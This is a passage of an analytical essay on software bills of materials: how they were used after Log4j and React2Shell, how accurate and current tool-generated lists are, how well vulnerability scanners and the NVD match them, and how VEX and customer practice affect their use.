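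### Finding the flaw and fixing it

Log4j's later history suggests that finding a flaw quickly would not have been enough. *Log4Shell and endemic vulnerabilities in open source libraries* (2022), from the US nonprofit research organisation MITRE, calls such flaws endemic, meaning that they persist long after a fix is available. According to MITRE, they persist because products that contain the library are hard to identify and hard to patch once identified. An SBOM helps only with identifying the products.

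Contrast Security found that organisations had updated only half of their copies of Log4j after a year. Sonatype found that 13% of downloads were still of vulnerable versions nearly three years on, down from 30 to 35% in its previous report. ITPro's *A concerning number of Log4j downloads are still vulnerable four years on* also gives about 13%, again from Sonatype's data. Downloads are an imperfect measure, because one automated system can fetch the same old file thousands of times. But anyone who downloads Log4j by name has specifically requested it, so not knowing where it is used is very unlikely to be the problem.

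Publishing an SBOM is not enough to ensure prompt repairs. *Policy-driven Software Bill of Materials on GitHub* (2025) examined SBOMs published by open source projects and found that high-severity vulnerabilities in their dependencies went unpatched for several months. This doesn't show whether the SBOMs helped, because similar projects without them may well take longer.

A second emergency could have provided a better test, because many more suppliers were producing SBOMs by then. On 3 December 2025, the developers of React, a popular toolkit for building websites, disclosed a flaw that became known as React2Shell. According to Sophos' *React2Shell flaw (CVE-2025-55182) exploited for remote code execution* (2025), the flaw also scored 10.0 for severity and affected other frameworks that relied on the same code, including Next.js. As with Log4j, a company could be exposed through a component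 it had never chosen.

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of how long organisations with and without SBOMs took to find React2Shell. SafeDep's *Unpacking CVE-2025-55182* predicts that security teams would benefit greatly from keeping SBOMs, much as ReversingLabs had predicted for Log4j four years earlier, but gives no measured times. DIVD (2025), a Dutch group that looks for vulnerable systems and warns their owners, set out to identify affected systems itself. Outsiders can often do this for a website without seeing an SBOM. Where they can, an SBOM's benefit is the time it saves compared with outside scanning, which may be much less than the time it saves compared with a manual search.

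How much a faster search helps also depends on how soon attacks begin. Rapid7's *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182) critical unauthenticated RCE affecting React Server Components* (2025) reports that working attack code was public on 4 December, one day after the disclosure, and that Rapid7 had seen attackers using the technique by 8 December. An SBOM that shortened the search from ten days to five would still have left its owner exposed when those attacks began, whereas a search that took an hour would have left time to restrict access to the affected system. The average reduction in search time could hide this difference, so a study should also report how many organisations found the flaw before the attacks started.

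### "Unproven", "burdensome" and "failed"

When OMB dropped the federal attestation rules in January 2026, it called the old approach "unproven and burdensome". "Unproven" is fair on the evidence above, but it is a weak objection. The policy had left SBOMs optional and nobody had set out to measure their effect, so we learned little about whether requiring them would work. OMB's decision to leave requirements to each agency is equally unproven.

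Judging whether SBOM requirements are "burdensome" means comparing the work they require with their benefits, and there are no good figures for either. If SBOMs had cut the 33,000 hours that one department spent on Log4j by 5%, they would have saved 1,650 hours, which is a lot for one flaw in one department. But suppliers would have had to produce and update SBOMs for years beforehand, for every product, including those that never contained a serious flaw. Whether the saving justifies the work depends on how often such emergencies happen and how easily a supplier can generate an accurate list.

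Some critics go further than OMB. In SecurityWeek's *Are SBOMs Failing?* (2026), Kevin Townsend writes that SBOMs and VEX statements "have failed", arguing that attacks on software supply chains are more frequent than ever. He cites the March 2026 attacks on Trivy and Axios, which reportedly infected tens of thousands of organisations. The article rests largely on the views of one researcher, Devashri Datta. Datta, however, places the problem at the deciding stage, arguing that organisations have plenty of data but no consistent way to turn it into decisions.

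The number of supply chain attacks doesn't show whether SBOM requirements sped up the response to vulnerabilities. In a typical attack, someone plants malicious code in a component that other people trust. Listing the component in an SBOM doesn't prevent this, and at first there is no known vulnerability for a scanner to match. An SBOM could help afterwards by showing which products included the malicious version, so the response to each attack can get faster even as attacks become more common. Sonatype logged 512,847 malicious packages in a year, an increase of 156%, but that growth reflects attackers' activity far more than the quality of software documentation.

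Some supporters of SBOMs make the same mistake. Sonatype's report suggests that a mandate ten years earlier could have "stopped today's supply chain attacks before they began". The report offers no evidence for this, and it is hard to see how a list of components would have stopped them. Damage would be a better measure than attacks, but it is hard to observe. The Review Board learned of no significant Log4j attack on critical infrastructure, but added that many organisations did not record such attacks and that nobody kept a central count.

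### How to measure the effect

A good study would compare organisations that start using SBOMs at different times. OMB's new policy makes this possible, more or less by accident, because each federal agency can now decide whether and when to demand current SBOMs from its suppliers. Suppose one group of agencies begins in 2027 and another in 2029. In 2028, researchers could compare them as follows:

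*effect = change in response time among the early adopters − change over the same period among agencies that have not yet adopted*

If early adopters cut their average search from 12 days to 5 while the others went from 12 to 9, the estimated effect of SBOMs would be a reduction of 4 days. The other 3 days would reflect changes that helped both groups, such as better scanners. The method works even if some agencies started out faster than others, but it assumes that the two groups would have improved at the same rate without SBOMs. Researchers can check whether the groups were improving at the same rate before 2027.

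The researchers should separately time how long an agency takes to learn of a vulnerability, locate the affected products, decide what to do and make the repair, and note when it puts a stopgap in place. Some of this information already exists, because CISA has kept a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit since November 2021, and federal agencies must fix each one and report their progress. The most important time to record is when an agency finishes its search for affected products, and agencies would probably have to start recording it. The search results should also be checked later, since a fast search that misses half of the affected products is no improvement.

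An agency that starts demanding SBOMs may also hire more security staff in the same year, which would make SBOMs look more effective in the comparison than they are. One way to check for this is to measure how quickly agencies locate flaws in products that every agency already knows it runs, such as a major operating system, since SBOMs should make almost no difference there. If the search time for these flaws falls as much as it does for other flaws, something other than SBOMs is responsible.

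Spillovers would bias the result in the opposite direction. A supplier that prepares an SBOM for one agency can use it to warn all its customers, including agencies that never asked for one. The comparison agencies would then improve too, and the study would underestimate the benefit. Researchers could reduce the problem by focusing on products that only one group of agencies buys.

The European rules offer another way to measure the effect. The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty starts 15 months before its SBOM duty, so the authorities will have earlier reports as a baseline. Researchers could also compare a company's new products with its older, exempt ones. A similar comparison is possible for medical devices from before and after March 2023. In both cases the newer products also face other security requirements, and it would be difficult to separate their effects from that of the SBOM.

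All of these studies would take years, but a government could learn something within weeks by running a drill. It could randomly assign security teams to work with or without SBOMs, give every team the same collection of products, announce a flaw in a library hidden in some of them, and record how long each team took and how many affected products it missed. A third group could work with SBOMs that were a year old or lacked transitive dependencies. The drill would measure how much search time SBOMs can save and how much of that saving disappears when the lists are outdated or incomplete. It would not test repairs or whether suppliers obey a mandate.

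## What SBOMs leave out and how they go out of date

Many published SBOMs omit components or give the wrong versions. Software tools generate nearly all SBOMs, and two tools given the same program often produce lists with little in common, mainly because they work from different material.

### Where a tool gets its list

*sbom-unifier* (Moriwaki, Kanda and colleagues, 2026) sorts SBOMs by the stage of a program's life they describe: design, source, build or runtime. Source SBOMs are the common kind, and tools usually make them from a project file or a lock file.

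Developers list the packages they want in a project file. A tool can copy the names and versions from it, but the file covers only direct dependencies and often gives a range, such as "version 1.4 or later", instead of an exact version. Zhou and colleagues tried this on Gym, an OpenAI library for training AI systems by trial and error. Gym's project file names 15 packages. Two popular tools, Syft and Trivy, listed only the five that had an exact version. The full set, with transitive dependencies, came to 32.

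The package manager, the program that downloads a project's libraries, reads the project file, picks a version of each package that fits the stated range, does the same for whatever those packages need, and records the result in the lock file. Not every package manager writes a lock file, and Zhou and colleagues call the ones that do "strong". A tool that reads a lock file has little left to work out, but it will still miss anything that did not come through the package manager, such as code that a developer pasted in. Lock files can also include packages that developers use only for testing, and tools differ in whether they list them.

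A tool can instead run during the build, the step that turns source code into a finished program, and record what the build selected for that release. It does not record what the program loads while running or the operating system that someone packages it with.

Anyone who has only the finished product has to infer its components from its files. This is easier for a container image, which bundles a program with the system files it needs, because the image often still holds the package managers' records. But much of the information about how components are linked is still lost. Zięba-Kozarzewski (2026), in *No Edges, No Verdict*, used Syft to scan 11 large public images. In the image for Apache Spark, a data-processing system, 5,450 of the 6,020 listed components were single files that Syft had not matched to any package. Across the 11 images, between 91% and 98% of the listed components had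 no recorded link to any other component. Most of these were loose files, but even among packages, the share without links reached 49% in one image.

### A worked example

Suppose a small program's project file specifies exactly version 2.1 of a web library, version 1.4 or later of a date library, and exactly version 4.0 of a testing tool. The package manager installs version 1.6 of the date library, along with three transitive dependencies. A developer has also pasted in some compression code. Tool A reads the project file and records the lowest version in any range. Tool B reads the lock file and skips packages used only for testing.

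| Component | How it got in | Tool A's list | Tool B's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| web 2.1 | Direct dependency | web 2.1 | web 2.1 |
| dates 1.6 | Direct dependency | dates 1.4 | dates 1.6 |
| tester 4.0 | Direct, for testing only | tester 4.0 | |
| http 3.0 | Needed by web | | http 3.0 |
| text 1.2 | Needed by web | | text 1.2 |
| zones 5.0 | Needed by dates | | zones 5.0 |
| zip 0.9 | Pasted in by hand | | |

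A common way to compare two lists is the Jaccard similarity:

*overlap = items on both lists ÷ all the different items on either list*

Tool A lists three items and tool B lists five. Only web 2.1 appears on both lists, because dates 1.4 and dates 1.6 count as different items. That makes seven different items in all, so the overlap is 1/7, or about 14%. If only the names had to match, it would be 2/6, or about 33%. Tool A's one real mistake is the version of the date library. The other differences come from what each tool read and how it treats testing packages. If both tools read the lock file and followed the same rule on testing packages, the overlap would be 100%, but both lists would still be incomplete because they would omit the pasted compression code.

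### How much real tools disagree

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap*, ran six free tools on 3,287 popular GitHub repositories, using the versions current in October 2024 and then those current in October 2025. This produced 55,444 SBOMs. With the 2024 versions, pairs of tools agreed on average on 7.84% of packages in C and C++ projects, 10.09% in Python and 12.77% in Java. The averages were slightly lower with the 2025 versions. The researchers divided the number of matches by the length of the longer list, which gives higher scores than the overlap formula above (one in five for the invented example), so the overlap by that formula must be lower still.

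Agreement varied widely around these averages. Syft and another tool, cdxgen, agreed on 64% of Java packages. ScanCode agreed with the other tools on almost nothing, which is unsurprising given that half of its lists for 100 hand-checked Python projects contained only the project itself and the other half contained only ScanCode. Excluding ScanCode's pairs raises the averages only to about 10%, 13% and 16%, so one bad tool doesn't explain the low agreement.

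Some of the disagreement comes from how the tools label packages. Microsoft's tool and ORT matched on 76% of C and C++ packages when a shared name was enough, but on less than 3% under the study's normal rule, which also considers the version and a standard package identifier that ORT seldom fills in. A person comparing the two lists would find much more agreement than the lower figure implies, but a program that looks components up automatically would not.

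When tools disagree, at least one must be wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. Wang and colleagues therefore worked out the correct list of 660 packages for the 100 Python projects themselves. The best tool found 58.5% of the packages and produced a usable SBOM for only 36 of the projects. The other tools that found any packages found between 12% and 43%. No tool gave the right licence for more than 18.5% of the packages it identified. The scores for versions are harder to interpret because developers had stated no version for 74% of the packages, and in those cases the researchers marked a tool as correct only if it left the version blank. They marked a tool wrong if it looked up the version a user would get.

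The poor licence result may be peculiar to Python. Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compliance*, compared the SBOMs that GitHub now generates for its repositories with those from Syft, Trivy and Microsoft's tool, using 10,000 repositories in ten languages. They then rebuilt the true list for 200 projects in each of three languages. In JavaScript, GitHub gave the right licence for 94.7% of the components it correctly identified. In Python the best tool managed 27.6%. The share of real components that each tool found also depended heavily on the language:

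| Tool | Python | Java | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 57.3% | 38.2% | 86.7% |
| Microsoft | 66.4% | 98.4% | 80.3% |
| Syft | 34.1% | 36.9% | 40.0% |
| Trivy | 32.3% | 54.9% | 26.5% |

An omission that users could easily miss partly explains GitHub's weak Java figure. When a direct dependency has no stated version, GitHub lists it but leaves out everything beneath it, without marking the gap. Every transitive dependency on a GitHub list therefore has a version number, which looks like a sign of quality but results from leaving out the difficult cases.

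The length of an SBOM is also an unreliable guide to its contents. All four tools reported similar numbers of components for projects in the Go language, but when Bhuiyan and colleagues compared GitHub's lists with Microsoft's item by item, the overlap was 76.8% by component and 32.6% when versions also had to match.

Merging several tools' lists helps a little. Moriwaki and colleagues combined the output of the same four tools for 90 projects, filling the blanks in one list from the others. The merged SBOMs still left completely empty 29% of the 39 fields the researchers examined, compared with 40% for the best single tool. Merging cannot correct a wrong entry, which they point out can do more harm than a missing one.

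All of these researchers generated the SBOMs themselves. People who keep SBOMs for a practical purpose might take more care, and *Policy-driven Software Bill of Materials on GitHub* examined theirs. Its researchers searched 26,823 repositories, removed test files and research samples, and were left with 620 SBOMs from 152 repositories (0.56% of those searched). The median file listed 93 dependencies, and 139 files (22%) contained no licence information. About half of the files came from Go projects, so the sample is weak evidence about other languages.

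Many published SBOMs also omit the links between components. Zięba-Kozarzewski analysed 78,612 files that developers had stored in public code repositories and found that 52.9% of the readable ones had no section for dependency relationships, although the 2021 minimum elements require one. Nearly half of the files came from a single automated project in 2022. Excluding that project lowers the figure to 42.3%, which is probably a better estimate of ordinary practice. If an SBOM lacks these relationships, a reader can see that a product contains a library but not which other component brought it in, so the reader can't tell which supplier has to update.

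### When the build writes the list

Zhou and colleagues argue that the tools are mostly not to blame. They attribute the inconsistent lists in earlier studies to the use of project files as input, because these files don't fully specify dependencies. They collected 2,414 repositories in Python, Rust, Ruby and PHP and instead gave Syft and Trivy lock files from strong package managers. The two tools' lists then overlapped perfectly (a score of 1.0) in every repository and always matched the true list of names and versions.

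"True" here means "in the lock file", so the experiment shows that both tools can copy a lock file faithfully, but not whether the lock file covers everything in the program. Pasted-in code, for example, would be missing from it. Lock files also omit supplier names and licences. Nor can the tools copy every kind of lock file, since both produced empty SBOMs from that of npm, the main package manager for JavaScript. Similarly, every JavaScript project in Bhuiyan and colleagues' accuracy test had a lock file, yet Syft found only 40% of the components and Trivy 26.5%. A lock file is useful only if the tool reads it properly, as GitHub's tool apparently does.

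Only 741 of the 2,414 repositories had a lock file in their main folder. Zhou and colleagues tried to generate lock files for the rest, and succeeded for 96% of the Rust projects but only 19% of the Python projects. They used only one Python package manager, so other tools would probably do better. A lock file generated now for last year's release may also describe a program that nobody ever shipped, because the package manager chooses among the versions available today.

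Java packages provide a test of SBOMs that come directly from the build. *Software Bills of Materials in Maven Central* (Gamage, Gonzalez Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) sampled 1.45 million releases from the main public repository for Java packages. Only 0.5% came with an SBOM, almost always generated by a plugin for the Maven build tool. Of 13,687 SBOMs in the more common format, 82% gave the same number of direct dependencies as the repository's own records, and only 47 of those disagreed on details such as versions. Matching the number of direct dependencies is an easier test than the ones above. Some errors were still large. One SBOM gave version 2.2.0 of a library where the records had 3.3.4, and another listed 231 dependencies for a release that had none on record, though the plugin also counts some internal parts that the records leave out.

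Together, the studies suggest that a list is accurate when it is a by-product of the build. A package manager needs exact versions to assemble the program, and if it picks the wrong ones, something may break and a developer will notice. Zięba-Kozarzewski's figures on links fit this explanation. Two tools that work from lock files, for Go and PHP, left out the relationships section in at most 0.2% of their files, while Syft left it out in 58%. The licence and supplier fields, whose absence breaks nothing, are filled in much less reliably. None of GitHub's 10,000 SBOMs included a supplier's name.

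### How lists go out of date

An SBOM describes one version of a product, so a customer who installs version 5.0.1 but has only the SBOM for 5.0 has a list that may be wrong. Suppose a product has 1,000 components, the supplier issues an SBOM once a year, and each monthly patch updates 20 components that earlier patches left alone. After six months, 120 of the 1,000 entries give the wrong version. These are likely to include the entries that matter most for security, because suppliers often issue patches to replace vulnerable components. A customer using the old list would look for flaws that the supplier had already fixed. The list also wouldn't show a vulnerable component that a patch had added.

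The minimum elements call for a new SBOM with every release, but practice seems to lag behind. In the survey by Xia and colleagues, 53.8% of respondents agreed that producers do not consistently regenerate SBOMs when the software changes, and 35.4% disagreed. The survey dates from the early days of SBOMs, so practice may have improved. O'Donoghue and colleagues report that practitioners neglect upkeep partly because they see it as a lot of work for little reward. Many tools also lack features for updating an SBOM as the software changes.

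These are opinions about updating, and measurements of how often suppliers do it are scarce. The policy-driven study left changes over time to later work, and *Beyond just a list of dependencies*, the SESAM project's summary of that study, also describes this work as planned. One weak clue is that 16% of the study's files in SPDX, one of the two main formats, used a version of the format from May 2020, but this may only mean that the developers had old tools.

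The dataset in *Wild SBOMs* (Soeiro, Robert and Zacchiroli, 2025) could help measure how often SBOMs go out of date. It includes the 78,612 files that Zięba-Kozarzewski analysed, and records when each file first appeared and how many commits (saved snapshots of a project) contain it unchanged. One SBOM for a Go program dates from May 2022 and appears in 52 commits. That does not prove it was ever out of date, since developers may have changed only the program's own code in that time. A researcher would need to count how often a project's lock file changed after its SBOM last did. If the lock file had changed 30 times, the SBOM would almost certainly be out of date.

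GitHub keeps its SBOMs from going out of date by generating them on request from the current state of the repository, but Bhuiyan and colleagues note that it cannot generate one for an earlier state. A hospital running a two-year-old release can get a list of what is in the developers' current code, but not of what is in the version it has installed. To make that list available later, someone has to save a copy at each release.

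Customers of a hosted service cannot tell which release is running, and during an update different machines may be running different versions. A provider that updates its service ten times a day would produce about 3,650 SBOMs a year. An automated build could easily generate them, but an SBOM sent to a customer in January would be nearly useless in March.

An SBOM can change even when the software does not, because the tools that generate SBOMs change. When Wang and colleagues compared each tool's 2025 results with its 2024 results, the average agreement on packages was only 47% for Python, 52% for C and C++, and 53% for Java. Microsoft's tool was fairly stable, with over 90% agreement except in Python, while ORT matched under 10% of its earlier packages in one of its two formats. A customer who compares this year's SBOM with last year's to see what the supplier changed may mostly see differences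 caused by an update to the supplier's SBOM tool. This is a good reason for the 2026 requirement to record the tool's name and version.

### Valid but nearly empty

Buyers and regulators often check whether an SBOM follows its format, because a program can do this in seconds. But an SBOM needs very little information to pass. CycloneDX, one of the two main formats, has only two mandatory fields, the format's name and version number. Wang and colleagues tested six tools, and all of them filled in every mandatory field every time. Yet for some projects, the SBOMs made by one of the tools, ScanCode, listed no component except ScanCode itself. The researchers call this an "illusion of completeness".

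A stricter check might also require a section for dependency relationships, but an empty section would pass, which arguably makes it worse than a missing one. Zięba-Kozarzewski found 4,855 files that had the section but no usable link in it. Among Trivy's files in the CycloneDX format, only 4.4% lacked the section, but 75.1% contained no links.

Quality scores have a similar weakness. The scoring tool sbomqs gave the policy-driven SBOMs an average of 7.07 out of 10, and the study concludes that their quality is good. However, earlier releases of sbomqs gave nearly the same median score to files without a relationships section (6.4) as to files whose components were mostly linked (6.5). The score distinguished these groups better once Zięba-Kozarzewski excluded the files from the large automated project, partly because one of its criteria rewards having a dependency link. But it mainly measures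 how many fields are filled in, so a list that omits half of the product can still score high.

A useful SBOM can also fail a compliance check. Every GitHub SBOM falls short of the 2021 minimum elements because it does not name suppliers. Yet GitHub's SBOMs for JavaScript projects include 87% of the real components and give the right version for 90% of those. They are much more useful for finding a vulnerable library than a valid file that lists only the tool that made it.

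It would help if suppliers marked where their lists may be incomplete. CycloneDX has a field for stating whether a list is complete, but only 59 of the 61,691 files in that format used it. Without that statement, a reader cannot tell whether an unlisted component is absent from the product or the tool missed it. A supplier could still wrongly claim that a list is complete, so a buyer who wants to check it needs something to compare it with. The lock file would be the obvious choice for names and versions, but suppliers of commercial products normally keep it private. The buyer must then scan the finished product, which reveals less about its components than any other source.

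## How SBOMs are matched to vulnerabilities and used by customers

Even when an SBOM is complete and current, the customer has to use a scanner to check it against a vulnerability database. The scanner may miss a flaw in the product or report one that cannot harm it.

### Why names fail to match

A name and version number often don't identify a component well enough for a program to look it up. Two tools may write the same name or version differently. Zhou and colleagues found that Trivy recorded one Python library as "typing-extensions", while Syft kept the project's own spelling, "typing_extensions". For a Ruby database library, Syft added the processor type to the version number and Trivy did not. A person would see that these entries match, but a program that compares text would miss the match unless its developers had allowed for the difference.

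SBOMs therefore use standard identifiers. *A Practical Solution to Systematically Monitor Inconsistencies in SBOM-based Vulnerability Scanners* (Rosso, Jaffar and colleagues, 2026) describes the two that matter most for scanning. One is the CPE (Common Platform Enumeration), which combines a vendor, a product and a version, such as "linux", "linux_kernel" and "6.11". People choose the official vendor and product names by hand, and a public dictionary lists them. An SBOM tool has to match their spelling. If the dictionary lists a vendor as "acme" and the SBOM has "acme_software", the lookup may find nothing.

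A package URL, or purl, instead uses the name under which a package manager distributes the component. For example, `pkg:deb/debian/linux@6.11` is version 6.11 of the Linux kernel as packaged for the Debian operating system. Tools can generate purls automatically, but only for components that come through a package manager, so hardware and pasted-in code have none. The purl standard also treats the version as plain text and leaves version comparison to scanners. If a flaw affects every version before 2.10, a scanner has to count 2.9 as affected, even though 2.9 sorts after 2.10 as text.

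### What scanners skip without warning

Rosso and colleagues tested seven scanners on 16 small SBOMs whose correct results they had worked out in advance. They chose awkward but realistic inputs, such as a component that has a CPE but no purl. A scanner could produce the expected result, clearly warn that it had not checked something, or fail silently.

| Scanner | Expected result | Warning | Silent failure |
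|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency-Track | 13 | 0 | 3 |
| Grype | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| dep-scan | 7 | 0 | 9 |
| Bomber | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| FOSSA | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| Vulert | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| Snyk | 5 | 5 | 6 |

The scanners failed silently in 53 of the 112 tests (47%), even counting as successes the tests that Grype and dep-scan passed only after the researchers filled in an optional field. Many of the failures occurred because five of the seven tools did not look up CPEs. FOSSA displayed a component's CPE without checking it, so a user would reasonably have assumed that the component was safe.

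The scanners also read the version number from different places. Grype and dep-scan read it only from a separate optional field, while Dependency-Track and Snyk needed it in the purl. If a supplier sent the same valid SBOM to two customers, one customer's scanner could therefore find a flaw that the other's missed.

The researchers designed the tests to expose problems, and some developers have since fixed theirs, so the 47% is not a failure rate for ordinary SBOMs. But the same conditions occur in practice. A European company with about 1,000 employees gave Rosso and colleagues four SBOMs that two commercial security services had made for it. More than 100 components had no identifier, although the files contained the information needed to construct one. When a scanner finds no vulnerabilities in such a file, the customer cannot tell whether it checked every component. Rosso and colleagues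 recommend that scanners list the components they skipped and why, which would be an easy fix.

Results are much more consistent when the SBOMs are accurate. Zhou and colleagues gave Grype and Trivy accurate SBOMs made from lock files. Grype reported 5,615 vulnerabilities across the whole collection and Trivy reported 5,555, although they use different databases.

### Gaps in the National Vulnerability Database

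The US has run a National Vulnerability Database (NVD) for software since 2005, but AI models still have no equivalent. NIST copies each new CVE record into the NVD within about an hour. Analysts then add details such as a severity score and the affected products and versions, a step called enrichment. Until somebody supplies the product data, a scanner that searches the NVD by CPE can't match the record to any product.

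The analysts generally kept up until February 2024, when NIST's contract for the work lapsed. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026), the backlog grew from about 13,000 vulnerabilities in June 2024 to more than 27,000 at the end of 2025. NIST had promised to clear it by the end of September 2024, which would have required about 6,200 enrichments a month, but it has never completed more than 5,000 in a month.

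In April 2026, NIST stopped trying to enrich every CVE (NIST, 2026). It now prioritizes certain groups, including flaws that attackers are known to exploit, and lists the rest without scheduling work on them. It also moved the backlog from before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category. NIST will not automatically add severity scores or product data to these CVEs (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Users can email NIST to ask for a particular CVE, and NIST will enrich it if it has the resources.

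The number of new vulnerabilities has since far exceeded the forecasts. In May 2026 the Inspector General projected that the year's total would pass 60,000. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 by 13 November. Another count found 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the growth to people using AI to search for flaws. NIST enriched nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, a record. The same output this year would cover about 42% of the CVEs published by mid-November.

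Customers who mainly use open source packages may hardly notice the gap, because scanners can also look packages up by purl in databases run by GitHub and Google. Commercial products and hardware usually have no purl, so customers checking them depend much more on CPEs and the NVD.

NIST has often been late even with priority cases. The Inspector General examined 226 vulnerabilities in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws and found that NIST had not enriched 34% of them within one weekday. Federal agencies have two weeks to repair flaws in that catalogue, so a delay of several days takes up much of that time.

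CISA published a framework for better CVE data in September 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program*), and NIST has asked the public how to modernise the NVD. Better data from the organisations that report flaws would reduce the work for NIST's analysts, but the volume of reports may be harder to deal with. *VDB Woes* (Rants of Deranged Squirrel, 2026), a blog post about running vulnerability databases, identifies the two biggest obstacles as the time analysis takes and the growing workload.

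### Most matches are false alarms

Zhou and colleagues checked 113 scanner alerts by hand and confirmed only nine, a false alarm rate of 92.0%. The alerts came from 16 open source projects, four each in Rust, Python, PHP and Ruby. The paper gives the number of projects as four in some places, but its detailed results list 16. Twelve of the projects had no confirmed vulnerabilities, and one, the music organiser beets, had four of the nine. Excluding beets, the false alarm rate would be 95.2%.

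The main reason was that the projects never called the vulnerable code. A library can contain hundreds of functions, but scanners match the library as a whole. One Ruby project used a small part of activesupport, a large general-purpose library in which the scanners reported ten vulnerabilities. Almost all of them involved web attacks, and the project never loaded the vulnerable modules.

Function-call analysis, which traces the functions a program uses, can filter out many of these alerts. It reduced the 113 alerts to 42 and kept all nine confirmed ones. Zhou and colleagues say that it removed 61.9% of the false alarms, but by their own counts it removed 71 alerts, which is 68.3% of the 104 false ones and 62.8% of all alerts. Of the 42 that remained, 33 (78.6%) were still false. Keeping all nine confirmed alerts is also weaker evidence of the method's accuracy than it seems, because the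 researchers had used a similar search for function calls to decide which alerts were real.

The 92.0% comes from a small sample of open source projects, most of them chosen because they had a typical number of alerts for their language, so other software could have a quite different rate. A false alarm can also become real, for example if the Ruby project's next release calls one of the vulnerable functions. Some developers may sensibly decide to update the library without investigating, especially if updating takes ten minutes and investigating takes an hour.

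Automating the analysis requires data on which functions are vulnerable. The database for the Go language includes this data, and in a test on 12 popular Go projects, Zhou and colleagues' tool cut the number of alerts from 121 to 31. Most databases for other languages mention the functions only in prose, if at all. The analysis also requires the program's source code, which buyers of commercial products normally don't have.

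### VEX

The supplier has the source code, so it can analyze whether a vulnerability affects its product and use VEX to send customers the results. A VEX statement gives a vulnerability one of four statuses in a particular product: not affected, affected, fixed or under investigation. A scanner that reads these statements could hide the false alarms.

Zhou and colleagues object that VEX is only a communication format, which shifts the burden from the customer to the producer and does nothing to verify the result. Shifting the burden seems to me an advantage for commercial products. Suppose a supplier's product produces 100 matches and has 500 customers, and each match takes half an hour to investigate. The customers would spend a total of 25,000 hours doing the same work, while the supplier would spend 50 hours and probably get better answers.

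The lack of verification is a more serious problem. A supplier that declares its product "not affected" avoids having to repair it, and a customer without the source code has no easy way to check the claim. A contract could penalise false statements, but someone would first have to discover that a statement was false, which might happen only after an attack.

The burden is also harder to justify for open source maintainers, many of whom are unpaid. Fucci, Di Penta and colleagues tested maintainers' interest by offering VEX files to 40 popular Java projects that already published SBOMs (*Augmenting Software Bills of Materials with Software Vulnerability Description*, 2025). Each project depended on at least one component with a known vulnerability. The researchers submitted each file as a pull request, a proposed change that maintainers can accept or reject. After 60 days, maintainers had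 accepted two, rejected ten and left 28 unreviewed.

Those who commented mostly worried that VEX files would go out of date, and said they would adopt VEX if their build systems could update the files automatically. Some already used scanners and saw no need for another record. Only five maintainers completed the survey. Three agreed at least partly that adding vulnerability information was useful, and two disagreed.

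Nobody asked maintainers to do the analysis themselves, so the trial doesn't show that they would refuse. The researchers generated the files from a scanner's results, so maintainers could probably learn little from them that they could not have learned by running the scanner. The 28 requests may also have gone unreviewed more because they were unsolicited than because they concerned VEX. But the demand for automation is hard to meet. A program can easily regenerate a list of matches, while "not affected" is a judgement that may need checking again whenever the code changes.

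A customer's scanner may keep reporting a vulnerability that the supplier has correctly ruled out in a VEX statement. In Rosso and colleagues' tests, only Dependency-Track hid such a vulnerability based on the attached VEX data, and its users must start that step manually. Grype warned that it could not use the data, and the other five scanners still reported the vulnerability. FOSSA also overwrote the VEX data when the researchers exported the file.

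### Who asks for SBOMs, reads them and acts on them

Producing SBOMs is more common than using them. O'Donoghue and colleagues cite a survey of 138 practitioners in which 31 (22%) used SBOMs as consumers, 20 of them weekly. About four-fifths of the 31 used SBOMs to track vulnerabilities. The review also cites a Linux Foundation finding that 90% of organisations had started or were planning work on SBOMs. The two results are compatible because an organisation can produce SBOMs, or plan to, without reading any from its suppliers.

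There is less evidence on who asks for SBOMs. Nobody seems to have published how many federal agencies requested them under OMB's 2022 policy. A large customer can refuse to buy without an SBOM, but a small customer that insists on one may lose the supplier.

Customers are better equipped to process SBOMs than they were during the Log4j emergency, because free scanners are now widely available. Rosso and colleagues report more than 22 million downloads of Dependency-Track and 16 million of Grype, though many of these may come from automated systems, and many more from software developers checking their own products. A lack of skills may now be a bigger obstacle than a lack of tools. Fucci and colleagues cite interviews in which limited knowledge or expertise was one of the main reasons for low adoption.

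Companies in the middle of the supply chain seem to be the most active users of SBOMs. In another set of 16 interviews that O'Donoghue and colleagues describe, the practitioners who used SBOMs worked mainly at software vendors and system integrators, which build products from other companies' parts. These companies can replace a vulnerable component themselves, so they have more reason to read an SBOM than a customer who can only wait for an update.

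None of these surveys shows how often anyone acted on an SBOM. A practitioner who uses one every week to track vulnerabilities may fix them promptly or add them to a list that nobody works through. To find out, a researcher would have to trace individual alerts from the scanner to the fix, as well as ask people what they do.

### Confidential lists and buyers who cannot patch

Suppliers that share an SBOM may attach confidentiality terms because they worry that it could reveal proprietary information. O'Donoghue and colleagues include data privacy among the barriers to adoption. A customer that isn't allowed to share the SBOM with third parties probably can't use three of the seven scanners that Rosso and colleagues tested, because FOSSA and Vulert are cloud services and Snyk does its lookups on its own servers. The same restriction could stop a small hospital from giving the SBOM to the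 contractor that manages its security.

Confidentiality also makes bad SBOMs harder to discover. Rosso and colleagues expect that non-disclosure agreements and company policies keep many flawed SBOMs from reaching researchers. A better confidentiality clause would let the customer share the SBOM with anyone who needs it to protect the product, as long as they also keep it confidential.

If a hospital had SBOMs for all 300 models of connected device it uses, and a scanner reported five matches per model, it would have 1,500 alerts. At Zhou and colleagues' false alarm rate, which may not apply to medical devices, 1,380 would be false and 120 real. Investigating each alert for half an hour would take 750 hours, or over four months of one person's working time. Even then, the hospital's staff could not settle most of the alerts without the source code.

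The hospital normally can't repair the 120 real ones either. It has to wait for the manufacturer to test and release an update. Meanwhile it can disconnect a device, restrict the network traffic that reaches it or use a different model, but each of these may disrupt patient care, needlessly if the alarm is false. A short notice from the manufacturer listing the affected models and the safest temporary measure would be more useful to the hospital than the SBOM.

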